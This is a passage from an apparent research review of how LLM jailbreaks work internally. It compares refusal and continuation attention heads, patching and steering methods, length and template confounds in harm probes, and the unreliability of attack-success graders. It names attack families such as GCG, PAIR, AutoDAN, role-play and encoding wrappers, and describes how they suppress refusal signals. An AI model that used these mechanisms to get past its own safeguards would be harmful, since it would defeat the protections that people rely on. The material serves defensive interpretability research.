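Attacks that specify how the reply must begin cause the opposite problem. If a prompt requires JSON, the reply starts with a bracket, and much of the divergence comes from that bracket. LOCA may then select features that undo the formatting instruction. The reply could open like a refusal even though the model has not regained any ability to recognize harm.

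As a check, Kumar and Ahuja applied all 20 patches, generated full answers for 50 Llama prompts, and graded them with the HarmBench classifier. LOCA reduced attack success more than the other methods at every layer. This supports the ranking of the methods, but because the test used all 20 patches, it doesn't show that the average of six patches produces a complete refusal.

### Overlap, rank correlation and cross-patching

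LOCA explains one prompt at a time. To test whether several attack families involve the same components, researchers need to measure the effects of heads or features under each one and compare the results.

The simplest way to compare jailbreak families is to list the most important components for each and count how many the lists share. Some attention heads matter for nearly every prompt and would appear on both lists anyway, so a list computed from a prompt change that fails as a jailbreak is a better baseline than chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Overlap is harder to interpret for sparse autoencoder features, since a dictionary may contain several near-duplicates. One family's list could include a feature for illegal requests and another's a nearly parallel feature for violent ones, and these would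 not count as shared. Counting features as shared when their directions have a high cosine similarity reduces this problem, as does repeating the analysis with a second dictionary.

Rank correlation uses every component instead of a short list. Researchers rank the heads by their effect under each attack and correlate the two rankings. But most heads have almost no effect, so noise determines their order. Two families could agree completely on ten crucial heads and still have a low correlation over all 1,024. The correlation between two halves of the same family shows the highest value to expect between different families.

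Cross-patching tests the components directly. Researchers select them using attack A, then patch the same components in successful examples of attack B, with values from B's own plain requests. If R is the share of prompts on which refusal returns, the transfer is

$$T_{A\to B} = \frac{R_{A\to B}-R_{\text{random}\to B}}{R_{B\to B}-R_{\text{random}\to B}} .$$

Suppose A's components restore refusal on 60% of B's prompts, B's own components on 90%, and random ones on 10%. Then T is (60 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 0.63. All three sets need to be the same size and come from the same layers, preferably early ones, before any common refusal stage. None of the component studies discussed here ran this test across families, so their evidence for or against shared components is less direct.

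### Two attention heads under seven attacks

The broadest comparison comes from He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*. They examined seven attacks on two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B and two Vicuna models, which are fine-tuned versions of Llama. They scored each component c by how much its output directly favours a refusal word over an affirmative one:

$$rs_c = F_c(x)\,W_U[:,w_-] - F_c(x)\,W_U[:,w_+] .$$

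F_c(x) is the component's output, and W_U is the matrix that turns activations into a score for each word in the vocabulary. For Llama 2 7B, the refusal word w₋ was "Sorry" and the affirmative word w₊ was "Sure". A head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful prompts, and a head in layer 26 contributed most to affirmation on harmless ones. The table gives their activity on Llama 2 7B, scaled so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head scores 1 on harmless ones.

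| Prompts | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful requests | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (stories nested inside stories) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GPTFuzz (automatically varied templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| ReNeLLM (a request hidden in a task such as completing a table) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (an encrypted request inside code) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
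| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |

He et al. conclude that all the attacks suppress the refusal signal and strengthen the affirmative one, but their results for this model don't support that. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head at 0.9997, and AutoDAN barely changes the affirmation head. The attacks seem to affect these heads in several distinct ways rather than follow a general pattern.

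Some of those differences may come from how the replies begin. He and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse first and then answer. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active while the model wrote its opening refusal, but its activity faded before the harmful part. AutoDAN's high score in the table could therefore reflect this opening refusal rather than a different way of overcoming refusal.

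The scoring method is also limited because it counts only what a head writes directly towards the two words. A head that recognizes harm in layer 8 and acts through later components would score close to zero, so the important heads unsurprisingly all appeared in later layers. He et al. did not patch or ablate the two heads, so the table shows how their activity varies but not whether any attack depends on them.

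The same heads were the most important in Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, but the attacks affected them differently in the two models. Ranking the seven attacks by the refusal head's activity in each model gives a rank correlation of about −0.36. With only seven attacks, this isn't distinguishable from zero, but it is not the strong agreement that a shared component might suggest.

### Heads that refuse and heads that continue

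*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence on individual attention heads. Their attack takes a phrase that invites the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's message to just after the marker that ends the message. The prompts with and without this change contain almost the same text, which largely avoids the token-matching problem. They studied Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

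They used path patching, which replaces one head's output with its value from the other run while holding the other components fixed. According to the text, they patched jailbreak activations into the refused run, but their formula gives a high score when a patch brings the output closer to the refused run, so heads that do nothing would score highest. The formula makes sense if they instead patched activations from the refused run into the jailbreak run.

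In follow-up experiments that don't depend on that detail, Deng and colleagues set the output of each of the ten top-ranked heads to zero. Removing some heads, which they called safety heads, raised attack success, while removing others, which they called continuation heads, lowered it. They then multiplied the outputs of up to three heads of each kind by five. The table gives the attack success rate on Llama 2 as a percentage.

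| Harmful requests from | Unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

A related defence strengthens one group of attention heads relative to the other during generation. It lowered the attack success rate on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%, but only to 53% when applied to random heads, so the choice of heads matters.

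To find out what the safety heads do, Deng and colleagues adapted Zhao and colleagues' test, in which an accepting answer means the request is harmful. On Llama, zeroing the safety heads cut correct detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads seem to help recognize harm. On Qwen, zeroing them left detection at 97.1%, while multiplying them by five reduced it to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues conclude that Qwen's safety heads control refusal itself. Heads found by the same procedure can therefore have different functions in different models, and counting overlapping heads would not show this difference.

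In Llama 2 7B, Deng and colleagues found the most influential heads mainly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27, while the refusal head that He and colleagues identified is in layer 21. The attacks may work through different heads, or the two methods may detect different ones. Running both methods on both sets of attacks would distinguish between these explanations. Deng and colleagues tested only one kind of attack and left suffixes and role-play to future work.

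### An attribution graph with four successful attacks

An attribution graph extends the comparison from single components to the routes between them. Each node is a feature, and each edge is an estimate of how strongly one feature influences another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) builds these graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on Llama 2 7B. The features come from transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a model's MLP layers.

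Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Wagle and colleagues compared the graphs in each pair by four measures, and only path rerouting was significantly related to success. Path rerouting is the relative change in the weights of the 20 strongest paths in the benign prompt's graph. Its correlation with success was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.72. For each successful attack, they then set the three most active new features to zero, but the model did not return to refusing in any of the four.

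Wagle and colleagues take the failures as a sign that attacks spread their effects over many redundant features, but four cases are too few to establish this. If each ablation had a 50% chance of working, all four would still fail about 6% of the time, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 60%.

A failure with three features may also reflect a poor choice of features rather than a distributed mechanism. The three features carried only about 15% of the activation that the attacks had added, and Wagle and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly active feature may have little effect on the output. In Kumar and Ahuja's tests, other selection methods often failed after 20 changes where LOCA succeeded with far fewer. The ablation also removed only features that the attack had added. If an attack works by suppressing a safety signal, a researcher has to restore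 that signal instead.

The path-rerouting result relies on comparing attack prompts with harmless requests. For example, a prompt that moves from cooking to explosives is paired with a question about cooking techniques. The two graphs therefore differ in topic and harmfulness as well as in the presence of an attack. At least three of the four successful attacks changed the subject gradually in this way, and every persona and instruction-override prompt failed, so the sample can't be used to tell whether successful attacks from different families use different routes. The graphs also cover at most the first ten of the model's 32 layers, and the heads that He and colleagues or Deng and colleagues identify are all in later layers.

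Wagle and colleagues tried to extend the analysis to 500 more pairs with unrelated topics. Path rerouting was exactly zero for all of them because the paired graphs shared almost no nodes, which left no paths to compare. This is the token-matching problem again, at the level of features. The 30 pairs support a hypothesis about attacks that drift from one subject to another, and a larger study could test it.

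### Damage to other behaviour

A patch that restores refusal may also make the model refuse prompts it should answer. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this for four steering methods in *PatchBench*, where they use "activation patching" to mean steering. They collected 400 prompts that had produced harmful answers, 50 for each of eight models. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five that reuse its dangerous words. They tested four of the eight models in their main experiment.

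The table gives results for two of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. CAST steers only when the activations match a chosen pattern, while AST steers on every prompt. The last column is accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

| | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours not refused (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.28 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.21 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.09 |

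CAST hardly affected general knowledge, but it raised the model's refusal rate on harmless neighbours by 26.3 percentage points. General capability tests, which Ball and colleagues used to check their steering, can therefore miss damage to the model's behaviour on prompts similar to the repaired one. The type of damage also varied. A third method, AlphaSteer, mostly made Llama refuse harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful one, and rarely those that shared only its words.

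These neighbours would also make good controls for patching. LOCA's changes apply to one prompt, so they can't directly damage others, but researchers could make the same feature changes on a harmless request in the same wrapper, as in the steering control. Kumar and Ahuja report no such test. Canesse and colleagues' harmful variants could also test whether an explanation describes a whole attack family, since it would have to keep working when the prompt is paraphrased or translated.

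### From one prompt to a family

Kumar and Ahuja explain single prompts because one attack may succeed for different reasons on different requests. Their case study of AutoDAN therefore doesn't show how AutoDAN works in general. That would require explanations from many requests and several templates, and a rule for combining them.

Counting how often each feature appears is a reasonable start but can mislead. Suppose restoring feature X makes half of a family's prompts fail, and restoring feature Y makes the other half fail. Patching both would reverse every attack, so the pair would look like the family's mechanism even though it describes none of the individual prompts. Reporting which features occur together would reveal the two groups.

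LOCA could also give different explanations for two prompts that share a mechanism, because several features do nearly the same job. It takes the best available change at each step, which doesn't guarantee that it finds the smallest set of changes or the only one. To see how much explanations vary for this reason alone, researchers could rerun LOCA on a prompt with its first choice forbidden. Disagreement between families is evidence of different mechanisms only if it exceeds this variation.

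LOCA can explain only successful attacks, so an average over all eligible pairs mostly describes the attack types that succeed most often. Researchers should give each attack family equal weight and compare families on the same requests where possible. They could then identify features that recur in one part of a family, patch them in prompts from held-out templates, and compare the results with those from patches chosen for each prompt. If patching the recurring features restores refusal nearly as often, the single-prompt explanations support a claim about the family.

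## Length, template and dataset effects

A jailbreak can change a prompt's length, vocabulary and layout, and the activations reflect these changes even if the model still refuses. For example, a role-play attack can turn a ten-word question into a 300-word story. These side effects can make unrelated attacks look alike or make attacks that work the same way look different.

### What changes along with refusal

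| Change | False similarity | False difference |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two long attacks both shift activations away from short plain requests | A 20-token suffix and a 300-token story shift them by different amounts |
| Format | Two attacks that both use numbered rules shift activations towards other rule lists | The same trick, written once as a story and once as a list, gives two shifts |
| Vocabulary | Attacks share stock phrases about having no restrictions | Translating an attack replaces most of its tokens |
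| Token position | Two attacks end in a colon, while the plain requests end in a full stop | The last instruction token is a word in one attack and gibberish in another |

Suppose an attack shifts the activations by 1 along a length direction for every 100 tokens it adds. A story attack and a suffix attack defeat refusal in the same way, which shifts the activations by 1 along a second direction. A rule-list attack works differently and shifts them by 1 along a third.

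| Attack | Tokens added | Total shift |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 200 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Rule list | 200 | (2, 0, 1) |
| Suffix | 20 | (0.2, 1, 0) |

The cosine similarity is 0.80 between the story and the rule list and 0.61 between the story and the suffix. Without the length coordinate, the similarities would be 0 and 1, so length alone reverses which pair is more similar.

Real activations are unlikely to change this neatly with length, but there is reason to expect some effect, because an attention head's weights over earlier tokens add up to one and extra text therefore tends to leave less attention for the rest. Luo and colleagues measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. The system part of their prompts always had 13 tokens, and its share of the attention fell from 0.383 to 0.225 when they put a jailbreak wrapper around the user's request.

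### Length as a baseline

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, audited safety tests that send encoded requests to a model. They used JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones matched by theme. The harmful requests were slightly longer, at 86.0 characters compared with 73.8. Ranking the prompts by character length alone separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.654, so a probe with a similar score on these prompts may not be detecting harm at all.

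Encoding the requests does not remove the length cue, because longer requests stay longer. Measuring length in tokens instead of characters makes little difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes, the number of tokens per character rose about fourfold, but almost uniformly, and token length still gave an AUROC of about 0.65.

Luo and colleagues found a weaker length cue. Their length-only classifier had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62, even in settings where encoding made prompts five times longer. If researchers encode both classes, the extra length doesn't reveal the label. The two results show that researchers need to measure length in each dataset, because a benchmark with matched topics may not have matched lengths.

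A probe that has learned only prompt length can pass an ordinary permutation test, because shuffling the labels across all prompts breaks the link between label and length as well as the link between label and harm. A length-matched null shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length. For example, suppose 70 of 100 long prompts are harmful and 30 of 100 short ones are. A probe that labels every long prompt harmful and every short prompt harmless is 70% accurate, both on the real labels and after every shuffle within the two groups. A probe has to beat 70% to show that it has learned something other than length.

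Zhang and colleagues applied this null to the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The gap exceeded the null by 0.13 to 0.43 in three models, and the fourth model had no gap. Matching on length changed the gap by at most 0.024, so length accounts for very little of these models' behavior, although a probe trained on the same prompts could still rely on length.

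They had at first wrongly rejected their own results because they subtracted the length classifier's AUROC of 0.654 from refusal rates, which are on a different scale. A null has to use the same statistic as the result it tests.

### Words, instruction patterns and datasets

Wording can be a much stronger cue than length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on final-token activations from seven models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short word sequences (n-grams) was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. A probe's high accuracy on such data is therefore not evidence that it uses anything beyond the wording.

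Other checks support the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe at the first layer was already 97.9% accurate. A last-layer probe was as accurate on the base model, which had no chat or safety training, as on the chat model.

To separate wording from harm, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt but keep its grammar and length, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless versions. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B probes trained with harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

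| Test prompts | Correct label | AdvBench (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | malicious | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Harmful content replaced | harmless | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Replaced and paraphrased | harmless | 96.0 | 98.0 |

In the second row, the probes classified about four fifths of the harmless prompts as malicious. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn instruction patterns, meaning the typical phrasing of requests in a dataset. They also find that the probes depend on trigger words, since they flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, which contain words such as "kill".

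The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes often classified unfamiliar text as harmless regardless of its content. A Llama probe trained on another malicious dataset recognized only 41.7% of AdvBench requests and 29.0% of HarmBench requests as harmful. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests as well would show whether harmfulness still affects the probes' classifications without the familiar phrasing.

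These failures concern what the probes learned, and the models may well represent harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The probes could separate the training datasets without using information about harm, because the datasets were easy to tell apart by wording.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) suggests a remedy, although it studies probes meant to detect whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. A probe trained on benchmark questions and casual user requests labelled 94.5% of user requests as tests when they were rewritten in benchmark format. Adding conversational test prompts and benchmark-format user requests to the training data reduced the error to 7.2%. For jailbreaks, this would mean adding wrapped harmless prompts and plain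 harmful ones, so that the wrapper no longer predicts the label.

However, the conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset. The second probe may have learned to recognize that dataset, so its success doesn't show that it learned to distinguish testing from use.

Differences between datasets also affect probes that do detect harm. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the early-layer probe mainly distinguished between datasets. The middle-layer probe detected harm well, but its scores still depended on the source of the prompts. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of general instructions, it flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and 15% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. If a researcher takes role-play prompts from one dataset and ciphers from another, a difference in their scores could therefore come from the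 underlying requests.

Using the same requests for every attack avoids this problem but can put the same requests in both the training and test data. Zhang and colleagues computed a harm direction from plain requests and tested it on encoded versions of the same requests. It separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in all four models. When they held the test requests out of the training data, its score fell to between 0.618 and 0.811. They withdrew the result because the direction had partly fit individual requests. Jailbroken prompts are nearly always transformed versions of plain requests, so the same error can occur in any comparison that doesn't split the data by request.

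Encodings allow one more check, because a model can't respond to harm in text it can't decode. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect the content of encoded prompts, and the probes passed a permutation test for 14 of 15 encodings. Only two still stood out from encodings that the model demonstrably couldn't read.

### Crossing requests with wrappers

Luo and colleagues addressed several of these problems with a two-by-two design. They wrote each of the 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals in JailbreakBench both plainly and inside a jailbreak wrapper, for a total of 400 prompts. The five wrappers were a role-play scene, a claim of authority, a simulated unfiltered assistant, an instruction to begin the reply with a compliant opening, and a research pretext. Each wrapper used the same text for 20 harmful and 20 harmless goals, so the wrapper gave no information about which goals were harmful.

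Attention-based detectors usually measure at tokens whose position depends on the prompt, so a wrapper changes both the content and the place of measurement. Luo and colleagues also kept the measurement position constant by inserting three learned vectors into the system part of the prompt, before the user's text, and measuring the final token's attention to them. A classifier trained on another dataset turned these attention weights into a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. The researchers removed the vectors when generating the model's answers.

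On plain prompts, the score separated harmful from harmless goals with an AUROC of 0.936. With wrappers, the AUROC fell to 0.803, while the share of harmful goals that Llama 3.1 8B answered rose from 5% to 27%. The reported effects imply these average scores, relative to plain harmless prompts.

| | Plain | Wrapped | Effect of the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless goals | 0 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| Harmful goals | 0.65 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
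| Harmful minus harmless | 0.65 | 0.39 | −0.26 |

The bottom-right value is the interaction, which is the wrapper's effect on harmful goals minus its effect on harmless ones. If a wrapper lowered every score by the same amount because it was long or oddly formatted, the subtraction would cancel that change. The interaction is −0.257, with a 95% interval from −0.359 to −0.158, so wrapping lowers the score mainly when the goal is harmful.

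Four other internal scores, including one that inserts nothing into the prompt, also gave negative interactions. Their average wrapper effects ranged from −0.16 to +0.09. A researcher who compared only average scores with and without a wrapper could therefore have concluded that jailbreaks make prompts look more harmful or less harmful, depending on which score they used.

### The same subtraction with vectors

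Luo and colleagues worked with a single score, but the subtraction also applies to jailbreak vectors. Let a_j be the mean activation under attack j and p the mean for plain requests, with superscripts H for harmful and N for harmless. The corrected vector is

$$d_j = \big(a_j^{H}-p^{H}\big)-\big(a_j^{N}-p^{N}\big).$$

The first bracket is the ordinary jailbreak vector, and the second is the wrapper's effect on harmless requests. The earlier constructed model, in which attack A erases the harmfulness signal h and attack B adds a block b, shows what the subtraction removes. Suppose both wrappers also add 3 along a format direction. The late-layer activations (h, b, r, format), where r is the refusal signal, are then as follows.

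| Request | Plain | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 0, 3) |
| Harmless | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

The ordinary jailbreak vectors are (−1, 0, −1, 3) and (0, 1, −1, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.91, compared with 0.5 when there was no format direction. The corrected vectors are (−1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 0), and their cosine similarity is 0.71.

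The subtraction keeps only effects that depend on the request being harmful. It removes the format direction, but it also removes B's block, because B's wrapper adds the block to harmless requests too. Removing the block is why the corrected similarity is still above 0.5. At the early layer, before the model computes refusal, B's corrected vector is zero even though the block prevents refusal. Researchers should therefore report the ordinary vectors and the wrapper's effect on harmless requests alongside the corrected vectors.

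The corrected vectors also still have something in common by construction. Rearranging the terms gives

$$d_j = \big(a_j^{H}-a_j^{N}\big)-\big(p^{H}-p^{N}\big).$$

The corrected vectors for all attacks are calculated by subtracting the same plain harmful-minus-harmless difference, so they have the shared-baseline problem described in the discussion of difference vectors. If the wrapped differences for two attacks and the plain difference were equally long and pointed in unrelated directions, the expected cosine between the corrected vectors would be 0.5. Any wrapper that weakens the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, even if it only draws attention away from them, will also produce a corrected vector that opposes the plain difference. Researchers can compute corrected vectors for wrappers that fail as jailbreaks and check whether the vectors for successful attacks resemble one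 another more closely.

### Wrappers and the prediction of success

Template effects may help explain why Luo and colleagues' harmfulness score tended to rank successful attacks below failures (AUROC 0.220). Only 15.4% of the success-failure pairs used to compute this figure come from the same wrapper family. In the other pairs, the score difference could partly reflect the wrappers themselves. For example, a persuasive wrapper might also lower the score.

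When Luo and colleagues centred the scores within each family, the AUROC rose to 0.333, with a 95% interval from 0.236 to 0.444. Wrapper differences thus seem to explain only part of the reversal. The reversal also matters for defences, since a filter set to block about 5% of harmless prompts stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

Prompt length is unlikely to explain why successful attacks tended to score lower than failures, since it accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. The loss of attention to the system part did not explain the difference either, because the difference remained when Luo and colleagues divided the attention weights by the total attention to that part.

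The readout that Luo and colleagues trained to predict jailbreak success had an AUROC of 0.930 when its training data included every wrapper family. A baseline that used only each family's success rate scored 0.156 lower. The wrapper family alone therefore predicts success fairly well, but the readout also picked up other predictive information.

The readout had an AUROC of 0.875 on held-out wrapper families, which is encouraging evidence that it transfers, though over a narrow range. All five wrappers are readable templates around a goal in plain English, and three of them produced only two successes each. The result doesn't show that the readout would transfer to optimized suffixes or ciphers. On 350 WildJailbreak prompts, whose wording is more varied, a readout trained to predict success had an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words.

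### Differences between chat templates

Models also differ in their chat templates, which affects comparisons between them. Llama 3.1's template closes with five tokens, so by the last one the model has had several more positions in which to process the request. Another model's template may close with fewer tokens, or with ordinary words instead of control markers. The last template token has the same role in both models, but the text and the number of steps before it differ. Some templates also insert a default system message if the researcher supplies none, so two models given the same user prompt may receive different instructions before it.

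Small template changes can affect refusal within a single model. As a control for their inserted vectors, Luo and colleagues ran 300 harmful prompts with an added system template and no vectors. Attack success fell from 20.7% to 15.7%. Repeating the original run with a different batch size raised the original rate by only one percentage point, to 21.7%.

When comparing models, it is better to use each model's own template and then vary it, for example by adding and removing a system message, than to remove all templates. Chat models learned to refuse with the template in place, and Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B refused far fewer harmful requests without its template's closing tokens. If the cosine between two attacks changes as much across one model's template variants as it does between two models, the difference between the models may come from their templates.

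### Matching, padding and neutral wrappers

Researchers can match lengths by choosing which prompts to compare. In Devbunova's data, the median length was 248 characters for benchmark questions and 113 for user requests. She divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew as many user requests as benchmark questions from each, which left 1,076 prompts on each side with similar length distributions. The method works only where the lengths overlap. A plain request of 15 tokens can't be matched with role-play prompts of 200 tokens, but researchers can still match two attack families with each other, or the successes and failures within one family.

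Where lengths don't overlap, researchers can pad the plain request with harmless filler. The filler should go where the attack puts its text, which is before the request if the attack is a story and after it if the attack is a suffix. The padding tokens that software adds when batching prompts of different lengths don't work as filler, because the model ignores them. In the earlier example, 200 tokens of ideal filler would shift the plain request by (2, 0, 0). Subtracting the padded request would then leave (0, 1, 0) for the story and (0, 0, 1) for the rule list, which are unrelated, as they should be.

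Filler made of real text has its own topic and style, and a long run of repeated words is itself an unusual prompt. Using several kinds of filler shows how much the result depends on the choice. Giving each attack its own filler also helps, because two vectors computed by subtracting the same padded baseline would again share a component.

A neutral wrapper imitates the attack's format as well as its length, leaving out only the part meant to defeat refusal. But a wrapper that seems neutral may still affect the model. Zhang and colleagues tested encoded prompts that begin with a sentence stating that the request uses lookalike letters. As a control, they put the same sentence before unencoded requests. The table gives refusal rates as percentages.

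| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, with announcement | Harmless, plain | Harmless, with announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 99 | 10 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | 92 | 11 | 12 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 | 98 | 16 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 | 60 | 1 | 12 |

A sentence announcing the encoding was enough to make Llama refuse 83% of harmless requests, but it had almost no effect on Qwen. Encoding the letters as well raised Llama's refusal rate only to 99%. Researchers who compared only plain and encoded requests would therefore have attributed the whole increase to the encoding, although the announcement caused most of it. On Qwen, the encoding caused nearly all of the change, raising refusal of harmless requests from 12% to 33%. Before using a supposedly neutral wrapper as a baseline, researchers therefore need to check how often each model refuses harmless requests placed in it.

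### Failed attempts from the same family

Failed jailbreak attempts are often the closest match to successful ones because they share the attack's format, vocabulary and approximate length. For optimized suffixes, a researcher can keep the request fixed and compare successful and failed suffixes of equal length. Both are unreadable strings at the end of the prompt, so a difference between their activations is less likely to come from format.

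A fixed role-play template produces only one prompt per request, which makes it harder to compare success and failure on the same request. Comparing requests that succeeded with different requests that failed introduces differences in topic and severity. Researchers can instead reword the template and look for requests that succeed under some versions and fail under others, ideally using versions of similar length.

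Generating several answers to one prompt doesn't provide such a pair, because the prompt's activations are the same whether the model complies or refuses. It does provide a success rate for each prompt, which researchers can compare with the prompt's activations. Luo and colleagues generated five answers per prompt, and their harmfulness score still tended to be lower for the more successful prompts, with an AUROC of 0.206. All of these comparisons depend on labelling successes and failures correctly, because mislabelled attempts mix the two groups that the control is meant to separate.

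## Errors in judging which attacks succeeded

A grader is the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a jailbreak attempt succeeded. Researchers rely on its judgments when they choose which attacks to study, select successful examples, label data for a probe and score the model's answers after an intervention. They can mistake a grading error at any of these steps for a finding about activations.

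Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that test models with adversarial prompts. Only 13 used human annotation, and 23 gave no definition of harm.

### Exclusions after manual reading

Ball and colleagues graded replies with Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta built to flag unsafe text, and Llama 3 8B, which they prompted to score replies from 0 to 5. They took the higher of the two scores and counted anything above 4 as a success.

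Ball and colleagues then read replies themselves and found that some success rates were far too high. The attack built on JSON examples had a recorded ASR of 100% on Llama 3 8B, but the model had only repeated the question. Payload splitting had a recorded ASR of 85.5% on Qwen, which also often just repeated the question. They excluded these cases, along with payload splitting on MPT and Llama 3.2 3B.

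Taking the higher score may have contributed to the problem. The scale gives a 0 to replies that don't answer, such as a repeated question, but a high score from Llama Guard overrides it. Without the manual reading, some "successful" steering examples would have contained no harmful answer. Any vector that turned those replies into refusals would have seemed to reverse a jailbreak, even though the jailbreak had not succeeded.

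Ball and colleagues also read replies by hand in their main steering tests, but not in every other test. Llama Guard alone graded the tests at other layers, and the two automated graders scored the test in which adding jailbreak vectors made models answer plain requests. If an added vector made a model repeat the question, the graders could have counted the reply as harmful, so those results are less reliable than the results from subtracting vectors.

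### One classifier for labels and interventions

Kirch and colleagues produced their probe labels with the HarmBench classifier, a language model fine-tuned to decide whether a reply carries out a harmful request. They write that it agreed well with human judgments, but the validation in their appendix compares it only with StrongREJECT, another automated grader. The attack success rates from the two graders had a rank correlation of 0.82 across datasets and models.

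Two graders' success rates can correlate even when the graders disagree about individual replies. If each marks 10 of 100 replies as successes, their rates match even if they have none of those replies in common. This matters when training a probe, which uses the individual labels rather than the rates.

Some of the 35 attacks include an instruction to reply in Base64. With one version of its prompt, the classifier accepts only replies that are in English or easy for English speakers to recognize, so it may record successes under these attacks as failures. That would make these attacks look different from the rest for reasons unrelated to the target model.

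Kirch and colleagues used the same classifier to score interventions guided by their probes. If a probe had learned some of the classifier's mistakes, steering towards "success" could produce more replies that the classifier wrongly flags. Scoring the interventions with a different grader would help check for this.

### How often graders are wrong

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders (the HarmBench classifier and three small prompted language models) with human labels on 596 replies. Precision is the share of recorded successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the grader finds. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the replies were harmful. The last column gives the ASR that each grader would report for the same replies.

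| Grader | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3 |

The three language models' low recall may partly reflect the wording of their prompts, which Gao did not tune. Larger graders with explicit criteria can do better. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight graders, GPT-4o with a prompt that stated criteria for harm came closest to the human labels.

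Adding harmless text around a harmful reply also changed graders' verdicts. Gao tested this on replies that each grader had correctly marked harmful. A refusal sentence at the start changed between 39% and 88% of the prompted graders' verdicts, and presenting the reply as dialogue from a thriller changed between 41% and 60%. The HarmBench classifier's verdict changed in at most 1.5% of these cases. In an audit of 80 changed verdicts, every reply still contained the harmful content, although the refusal sentence misled a human annotator twice.

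Some jailbreaks produce replies with framings like these. Developer Mode prompts, for example, can make a model refuse before it answers, and role-play attacks often produce fiction. A prompted grader could therefore miss more successes among these attacks than among suffix attacks, which usually add no such framing.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a harder test. The researchers sent plain requests and four kinds of attack to four models, then gave human labellers only the replies that StrongREJECT had marked harmful. The labellers judged just 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round, but its account of the scores fits the counts.)

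On a balanced sample of these replies, four other graders were on average only slightly more accurate than guessing. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate for Gemma 27B. Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. Another grader, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack.

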